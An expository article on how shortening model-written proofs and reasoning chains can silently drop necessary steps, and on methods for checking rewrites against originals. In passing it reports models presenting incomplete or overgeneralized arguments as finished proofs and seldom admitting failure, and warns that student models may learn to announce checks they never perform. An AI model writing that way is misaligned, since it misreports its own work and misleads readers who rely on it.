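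Working modulo 4 does succeed. Squares leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so x² − 5y², which leaves the same remainder as x² − y², can only leave 0, 1 or 3. But 4 isn't prime, so a reader following the hint is unlikely to try it, and one who did would prove the same theorem by a different argument. Deleting one digit caused this problem and barely shortened the proof.

### What graders object to in model-written proofs

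The largest collection of human judgements on such faults is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). It contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school-level competitions. Thirteen judges graded the proofs over four weeks. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of national selection for it. Each judge saw the problem, the proof without the model's name and, where one existed, an official solution, then marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason.

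The judges accepted 43% of the proofs. Two judges checked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². An agreement rate of 90.4% then implies that each judge errs about 5% of the time.

A correct final answer was not a reliable sign of a correct proof. On problems with a final answer, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy fell by 8% when the proof also had to be correct, and o3's fell by almost 30%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

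To be marked correct, a proof had to be good enough for at least 5 of the 7 points in a normal competition. The instructions therefore tolerated a missed edge case if it was easy to settle, or a skipped step that follows "without much reasoning or manual work". They told judges to reject a proof for any of these faults:

- It calls a step trivial when the reason is not immediately obvious.
- It omits a computation with a lot of algebra, even if it outlines the method.
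- It generalizes from a pattern without describing the pattern rigorously or proving the properties it needs.
- It cites a theorem that a reader cannot readily look up.

Partway through the project, the judges also began to receive a list of possible problems in each proof, written by o4-mini. The prompt for these lists has categories for overgeneralization, oversimplification, skipped computations, non-standard citations, missing edge cases and wrong final answers. A lost converse or a lost dependence on r would have to go under "Other". Dekoninck and colleagues give no counts for the categories, so the corpus cannot show which fault is most common.

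Their example of overgeneralization is Grok 3 Mini's solution to a problem about all acute-angled triangles. The solution notes that the claim holds for an equilateral triangle, then reports coordinate calculations for a few specific triangles and attributes the discrepancies to rounding. It appeals to symmetry to cover all other triangles. The whole solution is written in the tone of a proof.

Other researchers have made similar lists. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) counts missing edge cases and skipped computations as logical errors. It also lists omitting or contradicting a given constraint. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) includes "boundary neglect", such as calling √x differentiable on the whole interval from 0 to 1 without checking x = 0.

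These are all faults in proofs as the models wrote them. They show what graders look for, but they do not measure what rewriting causes, because nobody shortened the proofs. One of the grading rules would also be unfair if applied to rewrites. The models were told not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that a model that called a step trivial could not derive it. When a rewrite calls a step trivial, the original may well contain the derivation.

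### Why the gap does not show

Words such as "so", "then" and "hence" survive when the sentence between them goes. Here is the proof above as running text:

> Suppose x² − 5y² = 2. Then x² leaves remainder 2 on division by 5. Squares leave remainder 0, 1 or 4. Hence there is no solution.

Without the third sentence it still reads smoothly:

> Suppose x² − 5y² = 2. Then x² leaves remainder 2 on division by 5. Hence there is no solution.

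The "hence" now rests on a sentence that does not support it. To see how little the wording helps, change both 2s to 4s:

> Suppose x² − 5y² = 4. Then x² leaves remainder 4 on division by 5. Hence there is no solution.

This reads just as well, but x = 3 and y = 1 is a solution. If the list of remainders had been kept, a reader would have seen that 4 is on it and caught the mistake at once.

An omission is harder for a reviewer to notice than a false statement because nothing on the page points to it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) makes this point about summaries, in which every sentence can have support in the source while a condition or a quantity is missing. To find the gap, a reviewer has to think of the missing item first. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about answer keys. In a production system with 43,227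 scored items, faulty keys left out acceptable answers about ten times as often as they included wrong ones, as judged by a model. If reviewers mostly notice and delete wrong answers, each round of review shortens the key without adding the missing ones. The same would happen to a rewrite whose reviewers only delete bad sentences.

Language models may also miss deletions because a deleted line leaves no text for the attention mechanism to attend to, as *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) suggests. In its tests, models found deletions much more easily when a placeholder marked each one. The skip markers in step-entropy pruning could likewise make omitted steps easier for models to notice.

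Readers also fill in steps that the text omits. In a logic puzzle from *LogicGraph* (2026), the conclusion "controlled" follows from the facts "operational" and "dispensers" only with a rule that connects them. One model's solution cited the two facts but left out the rule. An automated theorem prover rejected the step, but the judge models accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. Judge models can also reject valid steps. In another solution to the same puzzle, a model argued in a single step that one of two things must be true and that each leads to the same conclusion. The prover accepted the step, but the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as judge, called it invalid. These are single cases chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often either mistake happens.

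*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, describes a broader leniency. Human graders follow the argument from hypothesis to conclusion and take off many points when a step doesn't follow, while judge models tend not to give zero to anything mathematically coherent, even when it is irrelevant to the problem. A rewrite that has lost a step is usually still coherent, so a judge model may give it too much credit.

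Someone who has just read the original proof is probably in the worst position to notice a missing step in the shortened version, because they still remember the step. This includes anyone who rereads a proof they have just shortened.

A suspected gap is easier to check once somebody has named it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-120b judged both whole solutions to research-level problems and specific errors proposed for those solutions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. The test covers errors of every kind, not just omissions, but it suggests why writing "a direct check modulo 5 shows" is safer than leaving the step out without mention, since the reviewer then knows where to look.

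### Losses in summaries of scientific and medical text

The best numbers on what models leave out come from summaries of scientific papers and medical consultations. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they summarized. They looked for three changes, each of which makes a conclusion broader:

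- A statement about a specified number or group becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense, about the people in the study, moves to the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

In mathematical terms, these are dropped side conditions, or special cases presented as general claims. A broad conclusion of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Across all the tests, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26–73% of cases, and Claude models did so much less often.

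Across all the models combined, prompts that asked for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. When ChatGPT-4o was told to avoid inaccuracies, the number of its medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80. Rewriting solutions by prompting alone had similarly poor results.

Some of the articles also had an expert summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. For these articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified, and a change of tense is often harmless. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

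In medicine, a fact is more often missing altogether. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) reports that omissions are now the most common failure evaluations find in model-written summaries of patient records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-drafted consultation notes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

Clinicians also leave things out. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. In the larger of their two collections, 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies were missing facts. Their standard is strict, because a concise note can properly leave out some of what was said.

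They then tried to build test notes by removing one fact completely. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. So deletion does sometimes leave a trace. But in one of their examples, the examination section loses a finding and still reads normally, while the doctor's impression further down still relies on it. A proof has the same defect when it loses the derivation of a lemma it still uses, and the later mention makes the lemma look established.

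It isn't clear that people find omissions harder to notice than other mistakes. Judge models in this study were far worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content. But Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted faults. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the errors. If the models did worse on omissions only because an omission leaves no text to question, the physicians should have done worse on them too. This is weak evidence because the tasks were different, but it suggests that people miss many faults of both kinds.

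Lin and Welch detect omissions without asking anyone to judge what is important. They train a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, so that it learns which sentences of a record usually make it into the summary. The model then flags sentences of this kind that are missing from a new summary. The same could be done with published proofs. However, such a detector learns the habits of the people who wrote its training examples, so it can miss steps that they regularly leave out but shouldn't.

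### When a step can be left out

Leaving steps out can help the reader. One could also prove the claim about x² − 5y² by listing all 25 combinations of remainders for x and y and calculating the expression for each. Nothing would be missing, but a reader could go through the whole list without noticing that y makes no difference, which is the idea of the proof. *Further examples of apodictic discourse, I* (2025) argues that spelling out every argument in order is not necessarily the best way to communicate mathematics, even when the writer is not trying to hide anything. Smith adds that a textbook may do well to leave gaps for students to fill, whereas students writing for an instructor should include more detail to show that they understand.

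Even gaps that nobody has checked can be harmless. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) quotes Andersen's conclusion from her interviews that steps no mathematician has ever verified may not be rare in published proofs but are "quite innocent".

However, this tolerance depends on conditions that an automatic rewrite may not meet. A mathematician who skips a step has a reader in mind and usually knows how the step goes. If a referee asks for the step, the author has to supply it. As *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) notes, if neither the author nor the reader can fill a gap, the proof itself may fail. A program that deletes steps by their entropy doesn't take a reader into account, and there is no author to ask. The reader can look up the missing steps in the original, but only if someone has kept it and the reader has access to it.

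A cut is generally legitimate if the intended reader can tell that something is missing and can restore it by routine work from what remains. Squaring five numbers is routine, but choosing the 5 isn't, and neither is guessing that a formula held only for r between −1 and 1 when the shortened text gives no sign of a restriction. Calculations are often safe to cut if the rewrite states the method and its inputs. Cutting cases, conditions and dependences is much riskier and saves little space, because they are usually hard to recover and short.

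One way to test a cut is to try to reverse it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) proposes expanding each step of a proof into a more detailed derivation that uses the same reasoning and reaches the same statement. If the attempt fails, the step is suspect. For a rewrite, the result depends heavily on who does the expanding. A strong model can restore steps that a student could not, and the steps it adds may differ from those in the original. It also helps to try the shortened wording on a false claim, as with the 4 above. If the argument seems to prove the false claim equally well, the cut has removed a step that the proof needs.

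How much a gap matters also depends on which later steps rely on the missing one. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions and deducted more points when an error damaged a fundamental step, because a gap there usually leads to more deductions later in the proof. In a dependency graph, a fundamental step has many arrows leading to the steps that rely on it. But a step with a single outgoing arrow can matter too, like the final check in the n+1 example.

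Whether a lost step matters also depends on what the text is for. Nie and colleagues remark that errors acceptable in a proof sketch could cause severe accidents in production. An expert who wants the idea of the proof needs only "look at it modulo 5", but a student model trained on thousands of solutions in this style may learn to announce checks without carrying them out.

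## Checking that the answer survives

The most common way to check a rewrite is to look only at the answer. The direct check compares the rewrite's final answer with the original's. Indirect checks test whether a model can reach the answer from the shortened reasoning, or how well a student model trained on shortened solutions does on new problems.

### Comparing the two answers

*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* tested whether rewritten solutions kept their original answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote solutions in four ways, and a judge model compared a sample of 800 rewrites with their originals. Among the pairs the judge could compare, the answers matched in 95.2% when the originals were short and 89.5% when they were long. About one in ten of the comparable rewrites of long solutions therefore lost or changed the answer, so even this simple check is worth running.

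A matching final answer doesn't show that the reasoning above it is intact. One problem in the study is to find the energy needed to accelerate a 1 kg mass from 2 m/s to 6 m/s. The original solution calculates kinetic energies of 2 and 18 joules and subtracts to get 16. A program cut this text to about half its length by deleting words according to their entropy. The result contains the garbled line "KE11*(2)^2 = 0.5 Joules" and omits the 18, but it would still pass the check because it keeps "The final answer is: 16".

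The problem also asks how the observer's frame of reference affects the result. The original wrongly states that the energy is the same for every observer, and one of Gemini's rewrites repeats this. For an observer moving alongside at 2 m/s, the mass speeds up from 0 to 4 m/s and gains only 8 joules. Comparing the answers can't reveal this mistake in either text.

A match is also weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about one time in a thousand. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, it is right one time in ten.

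### Giving the rewrite to a model

*Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?* (2025) expresses the aim of shortening as a formula:

LLM(Q; C̄) ≈ LLM(Q; C), with |C̄| / |C| = α

Here Q is the question, C the original reasoning, C̄ the shortened version and α the fraction of the length that remains. A model should perform about as well with the short version as with the full one. The formula has no term for individual steps, so a rewrite can omit every calculation and still satisfy it, as long as the model can do the calculations itself.

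The *re-derivation problem* is that a model can reach the right answer from an incomplete rewrite by working out the missing parts itself. A capable model can find all n for which n+1 divides n²+1 without any help, so its success doesn't show that the rewrite kept the check of n = 1 or the word "positive".

Work missing from a shortened chain of thought can also reappear after it. When building their training data, Hu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model continue from each shortened chain, so the continuation could supply a calculation that the chain had lost. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) describes a model that did its concrete calculations in the final output after it was trained to reason briefly. In such cases, the answers can remain accurate even though the calculations are missing from the chain of thought.

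If the rewrite states the answer, the model can copy it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They divided the reasoning of stronger models into ten parts and gave weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. The weaker models either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first.

When given the complete reasoning, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones on AIME, with an average gap of 0.17 percentage points. One of the weaker models, Qwen3-0.6B, solves only 15.56% of these problems with its own reasoning. But when the models had to answer immediately, they were mostly copying, since 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text contained the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.11% of their first correct answers came before that point, so the models completed those solutions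 themselves.

The result also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the text stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to what the weaker models already knew.

### A control for re-derivation

One way to allow for re-derivation is to test the same model with no reasoning supplied, with the rewrite and with the original. If its accuracies are a₀, a₁ and a₂, the share of the original's help that the rewrite retains is

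(a₁ − a₀) / (a₂ − a₀)

If a model solves 10% of the problems alone, 45% with the rewrites and 80% with the originals, the rewrites retain half of the originals' benefit, a gain of 35 percentage points instead of 70. The model should be allowed the same amount of further reasoning each time, and the final answer should be removed from both texts so the model can't copy it.

The control is useless if the model doesn't need help. If it solves 94% of the problems alone and 95% with the originals, the denominator is only one percentage point, too small to measure a loss reliably. A weaker model solves fewer problems alone, which leaves more room for the originals to help, but it must still be able to follow them.

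Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) built a test of this kind in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave partial chains of thought from twelve reasoning models to two small models, which could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering. They point out that a chain containing only "the answer is 5" is very short and has no redundancy, but shows no work. They therefore repeated the ranking using only text from before the answer first appeared, and the order changed little (average rank correlation 0.84, where 1 means an identical order).

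The most accurate of the twelve models, gpt-oss-120b, came eleventh for how much its reasoning helped the small models. Its reasoning may leave out steps that the model doesn't need but a weaker reader does. In mathematics, small models that checked solutions raised fewer false alarms on the reasoning of models that ranked higher for helpfulness. This suggests that the test measures something useful about how much work a text shows, although longer texts generally did better too. Roytburg and colleagues compared different models' reasoning rather than rewrites with originals, but the same procedure would work for rewrites.

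Passing even this test doesn't show that every step is present. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 partial texts that didn't yet contain the answer but enabled a weaker model to solve an AIME problem it could not solve alone. The help was mainly an approach in 235 of them and mainly concrete progress, such as an equation or a partial calculation, in 234. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked. So a weaker model can often supply the calculations once it knows what to try, and a rewrite that keeps the approach but drops the calculations could pass.

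### Training students on the rewrites

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* describes a standard procedure for the other indirect check. Developers collect solutions with correct answers, shorten them, train a model on the shortened versions and measure its accuracy on other problems. This tests the collection as a whole, so the model's score may hardly change if one rewrite in twenty lacks a necessary step.

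The main experiment in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* varies how freely the rewriter may edit. At the first level, it may only remove redundant words. At the second, it may also delete, merge or reword steps. At the third, it keeps only the key information and can fuse several steps into a new statement. At a fourth, it discards the original structure and writes a new solution that follows a fixed template, with headings such as "Analysis" and "Reflection".

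The researchers varied the target length, the student model and the length of the original solutions. They tested the students on mathematics and on general questions, mostly academic and scientific. The table shows the percentage accuracy of students trained on 5,000 short solutions, with rewrites aiming for half the original length. The last column comes from the separate comparison of answers, for rewrites of short solutions.

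| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, general | Rewrites with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 67.1 | 53.1 | 35.4 | – |
| Redundant words removed | 68.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 | 99 |
| Steps edited | 58.8 | 48.8 | 40.6 | 91 |
| Meaning fused | 58.0 | 49.3 | 22.9 | 98 |
| Template imposed | 49.4 | 27.5 | 43.4 | 93 |

The direct and indirect checks give different results for the third level. Third-level rewrites kept the answer almost as often as first-level rewrites, but the Llama student scored ten points lower in mathematics. The student's score evidently depended on something in the rewrites besides the answer.

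Length explains only part of the difference. Gemini did not follow the target at the first level and kept 76% of the text, compared with about 60% at the next two. But when the target was 70%, Gemini also kept roughly three quarters of the text at those two levels, and the Llama student still scored only 61.5% and 60.7%. The accuracy figures don't show whether the rewrites lost necessary steps or the rearranged text was harder for the student to learn from.

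One example is consistent with missing steps in the training data. The problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The student trained on first-level rewrites calculated 2 + 5/3 + 1 = 14/3. The student trained on the template noted that f is undefined at x = 2, then wrongly concluded that the three values were undefined too. The researchers attribute this error to the loss of step-by-step calculations from the second student's training data.

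The ranking of the four levels does not always hold. On general questions, the template gave the Llama student its best score. When the original solutions were long, the Llama student's accuracy in mathematics was 27.1% with the originals and between 20.9% and 23.9% with the half-length rewrites, in no clear order. Training on those rewrites didn't always save tokens either, since the student trained on fused rewrites wrote 31% more than the one trained on the originals.

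A training test can detect severe, systematic losses. In another experiment, the researchers deleted words according to how predictable they were, which removed many numbers and symbols. One student trained on such text copied 2(x − 1) < 8 as 2(x1) < 8 and got the wrong answer. When the target was half the original length, protecting numbers, symbols and logical words from deletion raised the Llama student's accuracy in mathematics from 33.3% to 60.8%.

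### Solutions with known omissions

In *Zipping the Thought*, the researchers constructed training solutions with known omissions, so one can see directly whether a student's accuracy reveals them. Each problem is a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. Suppose the chain starts at 1, multiplies by 3, 4 and 2, and then subtracts 1. The three kinds of solution look like this:

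| Kind | Written steps |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 × 3 = 3; 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 1; 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Composed | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Implicit | 3 × 4 = 12; 1 − 1 = 0 |

The composed solution shows every operation but omits some intermediate results. The implicit solution gives the first 3 and the later 1 without explanation, so it silently omits half the operations.

The researchers trained models on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations and tested them on longer ones. With 32 operations, Qwen2.5-3B scored 99.8% after explicit training and 99.9% after composed or implicit training, so its accuracy did not reveal the missing steps. With 96 operations, it scored 94.5% after explicit, 92.3% after composed and 87.6% after implicit training. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.2-3B were 79.1%, 90.5% and 81.6%, so the shorter solutions helped that model at this length.

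The omissions did matter on problems with an odd number of operations. Students trained on pairs of operations did well when the number was even, but when one operation was left over, they scored close to chance (1 in 23). They had learned to do two operations at once but not one alone. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers later fixed this. In one example, the Llama model paired the leftover operation with a multiplication by 1.

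Shortened solutions also required more training data. Compared with a single pass, repeating 6,000 problems 64 times improved students trained on composed solutions but worsened those trained on implicit ones. The researchers conclude that when data is scarce, repetition helps only if the solutions still show the operations.

In a later experiment on real mathematics, Qwen3.5-Flash rewrote 5,586 competition solutions in the composed or implicit style, aiming for a third to a sixth of the original length. The prompt for the implicit style included an instruction to keep what "a mathematically competent reader" would need to verify the solution. A 7-billion-parameter student model needed more training data with either kind of rewrite than with the originals. The experiment measured only the student's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a competent reader could verify the rewrites.

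### When the answer is enough

Despite these gaps, checking answers is useful because it takes little effort, and a program can check a numerical answer without judging quality. Nobody has to decide which steps are necessary, which depends on the reader and is hard to judge consistently. If developers only want a model that solves problems with less computing, it is enough that the model solves as many as before with half the tokens. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the student learned the omitted steps from the rewrites or already knew them.

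But developers usually want more from a model than correct answers. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models adapted to reason more briefly with the unmodified versions. One method reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B handled safely from 68.8% to 58.8%, but raised its accuracy on questions in 29 languages from 65.9% to 68.2%. Judged on accuracy alone, the change would have looked like an improvement. Another method raised a different model's safety score from 71.5% to 82.2%, so shorter reasoning does not have to make a model less safe.

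### Why the check fails for proofs

Suppose the task is to prove that x² − 5y² = 2 has no solution in integers. The conclusion is already in the question, so a rewrite can delete the whole argument and still end with the right statement. Giving the rewrite to a weaker model doesn't catch this, because that model can also copy the conclusion from the question.

A reward based on the probability of the answer, such as the one in CRISP, fails for the same reason. If the question states the conclusion, the probability is already close to 1 and no step can raise it much. The length penalty then favors deleting steps wherever the method allows it, and an empty proof incurs the smallest penalty.

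Some proofs do have an answer worth checking. Giving n = 40 is enough to disprove the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because anyone can calculate that the result is 41². But "n = 1" is not enough for the problem about n+1, because a reader can check that 1 works but still needs an argument that no other value does.

Turning a proof problem into one with a numerical answer doesn't solve this either, because a correct answer can come with a faulty proof, as many of o3's did in the Open Proof Corpus. A better test would have a weaker model write out a full proof from the rewrite, but someone would then have to check that proof step by step.

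## Comparing the original and the rewrite step by step

Someone has to compare a rewritten proof with the original step by step to find out whether the rewrite still contains the argument. This takes more work than comparing answers, but the original provides a list of steps to look for.

### The procedure

The comparison has four stages:

1. Split the original into atomic steps. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, define an atomic step as "the smallest self-contained claim or transformation needed to progress the proof". Conditions such as "n is positive" need entries of their own.
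2. Mark the necessary steps. Following the dependencies backwards from the conclusion eliminates the dead ends. Steps that the intended reader can easily derive don't need a mark either. If the original proves something twice, the rewrite needs only one of the copies.
3. Look for each necessary step anywhere in the rewrite, since the rewriter may have reworded it, moved it or merged it with another. Note the sentence that contains it, so that someone else can check the match.
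4. Put the original away and read the rewrite alone. For every statement, find the earlier statements that justify it.

One rewrite of the four-step solution to the problem about n+1 reads, "Since n²+1 = (n+1)(n−1) + 2, n+1 must divide 2. As n is positive, n+1 = 2 and n = 1." The third stage gives the following result.

| Step in the original | Where it is in the rewrite |
|---|---|
| 1. n²+1 = (n+1)(n−1) + 2 | first sentence |
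| 2. n+1 divides 2 | first sentence |
| 3. n is positive, so n = 1 | second sentence |
| 4. n = 1 works | nowhere |

Someone who only read the rewrite could easily miss this, because each statement in it follows from the one before.

The fourth stage finds other faults. The original may have a gap that the rewrite inherits, and comparing the two would show no difference. A rewrite can also contain every statement in the original but give the wrong reason for one of them. This stage works best with a reader who has never seen the original.

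*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a prompt that suits this stage. It instructs a judge model to classify each fault as either a critical error, which breaks the logical chain, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the judge skips the steps that rely on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. A review that stopped at the first fault would miss any later omissions.

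### Why the comparison has to run both ways

A text *entails* a statement if the statement follows from it. A checker can find additions, such as an invented lemma, by testing whether the original entails each statement in the rewrite. This test doesn't find missing steps, because the original still entails the steps that remain, and even an empty rewrite passes. To find missing steps, the checker has to test whether the rewrite entails each necessary step of the original.

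This second test needs a limit on effort. Strictly speaking, the short solution above entails "n = 1 works", since anyone can calculate that 2 divides 2. The test should pass a step only if it appears in the rewrite or the intended reader can derive it from the rewrite in a line or two. A strong model used as the checker can easily exceed that limit without reporting it, which is the re-derivation problem again. One precaution is to make the checker quote the passage that contains each step or leads to it. A program can then confirm that the quotation is in the rewrite.

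Unlike a missing step, a missing condition can get past a checker that looks only for missing content. Suppose the original gives the formula 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) for r between −1 and 1, and the rewrite leaves out the restriction on r. The rewrite's broader claim entails the original's, so it passes the test for omissions. It fails the test of whether the original supports everything in the rewrite, because the original doesn't support the formula for r = 2.

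| What the rewriter did | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original |
|---|---|---|
| Changed only the wording | yes | yes |
| Deleted a necessary step | yes | no |
| Deleted a condition from a statement | no | yes |
| Added an unsupported claim | no | yes |
| Replaced a step with a different argument | no | no |

A rewrite that fits the last row can still be a correct proof. It has the same theorem as the original but a different argument, and the fourth stage has to establish whether that argument is correct.

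### Step coverage and what an average hides

The short solution above keeps three of the four necessary steps, so its step coverage is 75%, but it is incomplete for a student. The other proof of the same result, which places n²+1 between two neighbouring multiples of n+1, is complete, but its coverage is 25% because it shares only the check of n = 1 with the original. Step coverage measures how much of the original argument a rewrite keeps, so a rewrite with higher coverage can be a worse proof.

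The percentage also depends on how finely the checker splits the original into steps. If steps 1 and 2 count as one, the short solution covers two of three steps, or 67%. If step 3 is split into "n+1 is at least 2" and "so n+1 = 2 and n = 1", the short solution covers four of five, or 80%. The percentages for two rewrites of the same original are comparable only if the checker uses the same list of steps for both.

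High average coverage can hide many incomplete rewrites. Suppose 100 originals have 20 necessary steps each, and their rewrites keep 99% of those steps on average. Then 20 of the 2,000 steps are missing. If each is missing from a different rewrite, 20 of the 100 rewrites are incomplete. Reporting the share of rewrites with nothing missing, along with a list of the missing steps, is more useful.

An overall score from a judge model can hide a loss in the same way. In one problem from *QEDBENCH*, the task was to define the dual of a plane graph (a diagram of points and lines without crossings). A correct answer had to assume that the graph was connected. A human expert gave 0.5 out of 1 to proofs without this assumption, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9 and praised its structure. GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger judge, identified the flaw. However, the study also found that some judges gave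 generous partial credit even after pointing out a fatal error.

Grading schemes can prevent this by capping the total score. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write grading schemes for about 5,000 competition problems, which they used to train a small model to write proofs. Their example scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It gives no points for some claims unless they are justified, and it caps the score at 5 out of 7 for one kind of incomplete proof. A scheme for rewrites could go further and fail any text that omits a case, condition or converse from the original.

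### Miss rates against a reference solution

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use a measure very close to step coverage. They gave seven models competition problems to solve with and without the ability to run Python code, because they suspected that models with this tool let a program's output replace the reasoning. GPT-5 then split a reference solution into atomic steps and listed those absent from the model's solution. A step counted as present if the solution made the same deduction or gave an equivalent justification. The *miss rate* is

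number of missing steps / number of steps in the reference solution

If every step of the reference is necessary, step coverage is 1 minus the miss rate.

Among solutions with correct answers, the miss rate averaged 46.2% without Python and 48.8% with it. For GPT-5, it rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. Many problems have several good solutions, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues warn that the measure can penalize a valid one that takes a different route from the reference. The rates therefore don't mean that nearly half of each correct solution was missing. Dekoninck and colleagues face the same difficulty when they give a judge model an official solution alongside the proof it has to grade. The measure is better suited to rewrites, because a rewriter told to keep the argument shouldn't change the method.

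One example shows the kind of gap the measure can find. The problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two, plus the product of another two, equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through one group of cases by hand and found the set from 6 to 11, since 6·9 + 7·8 = 10·11. It then ran a program, which also found the sets from 1 to 6 and from 2 to 7, but the written derivation doesn't cover the cases that produce these two.

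A high miss rate is only a reason to examine a solution more closely. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues selected correct solutions with two other warning signs: a judge preferred the solution written without Python, and a process reward model had flagged an error. For each model, they then examined by hand the ten with the highest miss rates. Program output had replaced reasoning in 54.3% of the solutions they examined.

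### Deleting steps at random

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also tested the process reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 800,000 annotated steps. They took solutions it had accepted, deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps at random, and had it score the remaining steps. They report average scores of 0.89, 0.86 and 0.81.

For each problem, the researchers shortened both the solution written with Python and the one written without it. These figures show how often the reward model gave the two shortened solutions the same verdict, not how often it still accepted a shortened solution. The researchers wanted to know whether comparisons between the two kinds of solution would still hold if the text were somewhat damaged.

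A pair counts as agreement whether both solutions pass or both fail. At 20% deletion, one solution passed and the other failed in 19% of the pairs. In the remaining 81%, both passed or both failed, in unknown proportions. The share of shortened solutions that passed could therefore be anywhere from 9.5% to 90.5%, so the experiment can't establish how well the reward model detects omissions.

The acceptance rate alone wouldn't settle this either, because some of the deleted steps may have been redundant. Suppose only four of a solution's 20 steps are necessary, and the other 16 are repeated checks, restatements and lines any reader could supply. Deleting one step at random damages the argument with probability 20%, deleting two with probability 1 − (16/20 × 15/19) ≈ 37%, and deleting four with probability about 62%. A perfect checker should therefore accept more than a third of the solutions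 with four steps deleted.

The position of the deleted step can matter too. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted one intermediate value from chains of thought on school word problems and let a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, continue. The model reached the correct answer 42% of the time when the value came from early in the chain, 78% when it came from the middle and 98% when it came from near the end. A late deletion evidently left enough information in the text to work out the missing value.

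Random deletion also differs from what a rewriting model does. It leaves abrupt jumps that a rewriter would usually smooth over, and it is as likely to remove a surprising step as a predictable one. A better experiment would delete only necessary steps from one set of solutions and only redundant steps from another, then smooth over the gaps in both. A good checker should reject the first set and accept the second.

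### Judging completeness in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, come closest to checking rewrites against their originals on a large scale. They compare the style of different models' proofs on 382 competition problems. To measure a proof's conciseness, they have GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shorten it as far as it can, then divide the original word count by the new one. This ratio is meaningful only if the shortened proof is still the same argument. On average, a proof by DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 1.43 times as long as its shortened version, and one by Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.51 times as long.

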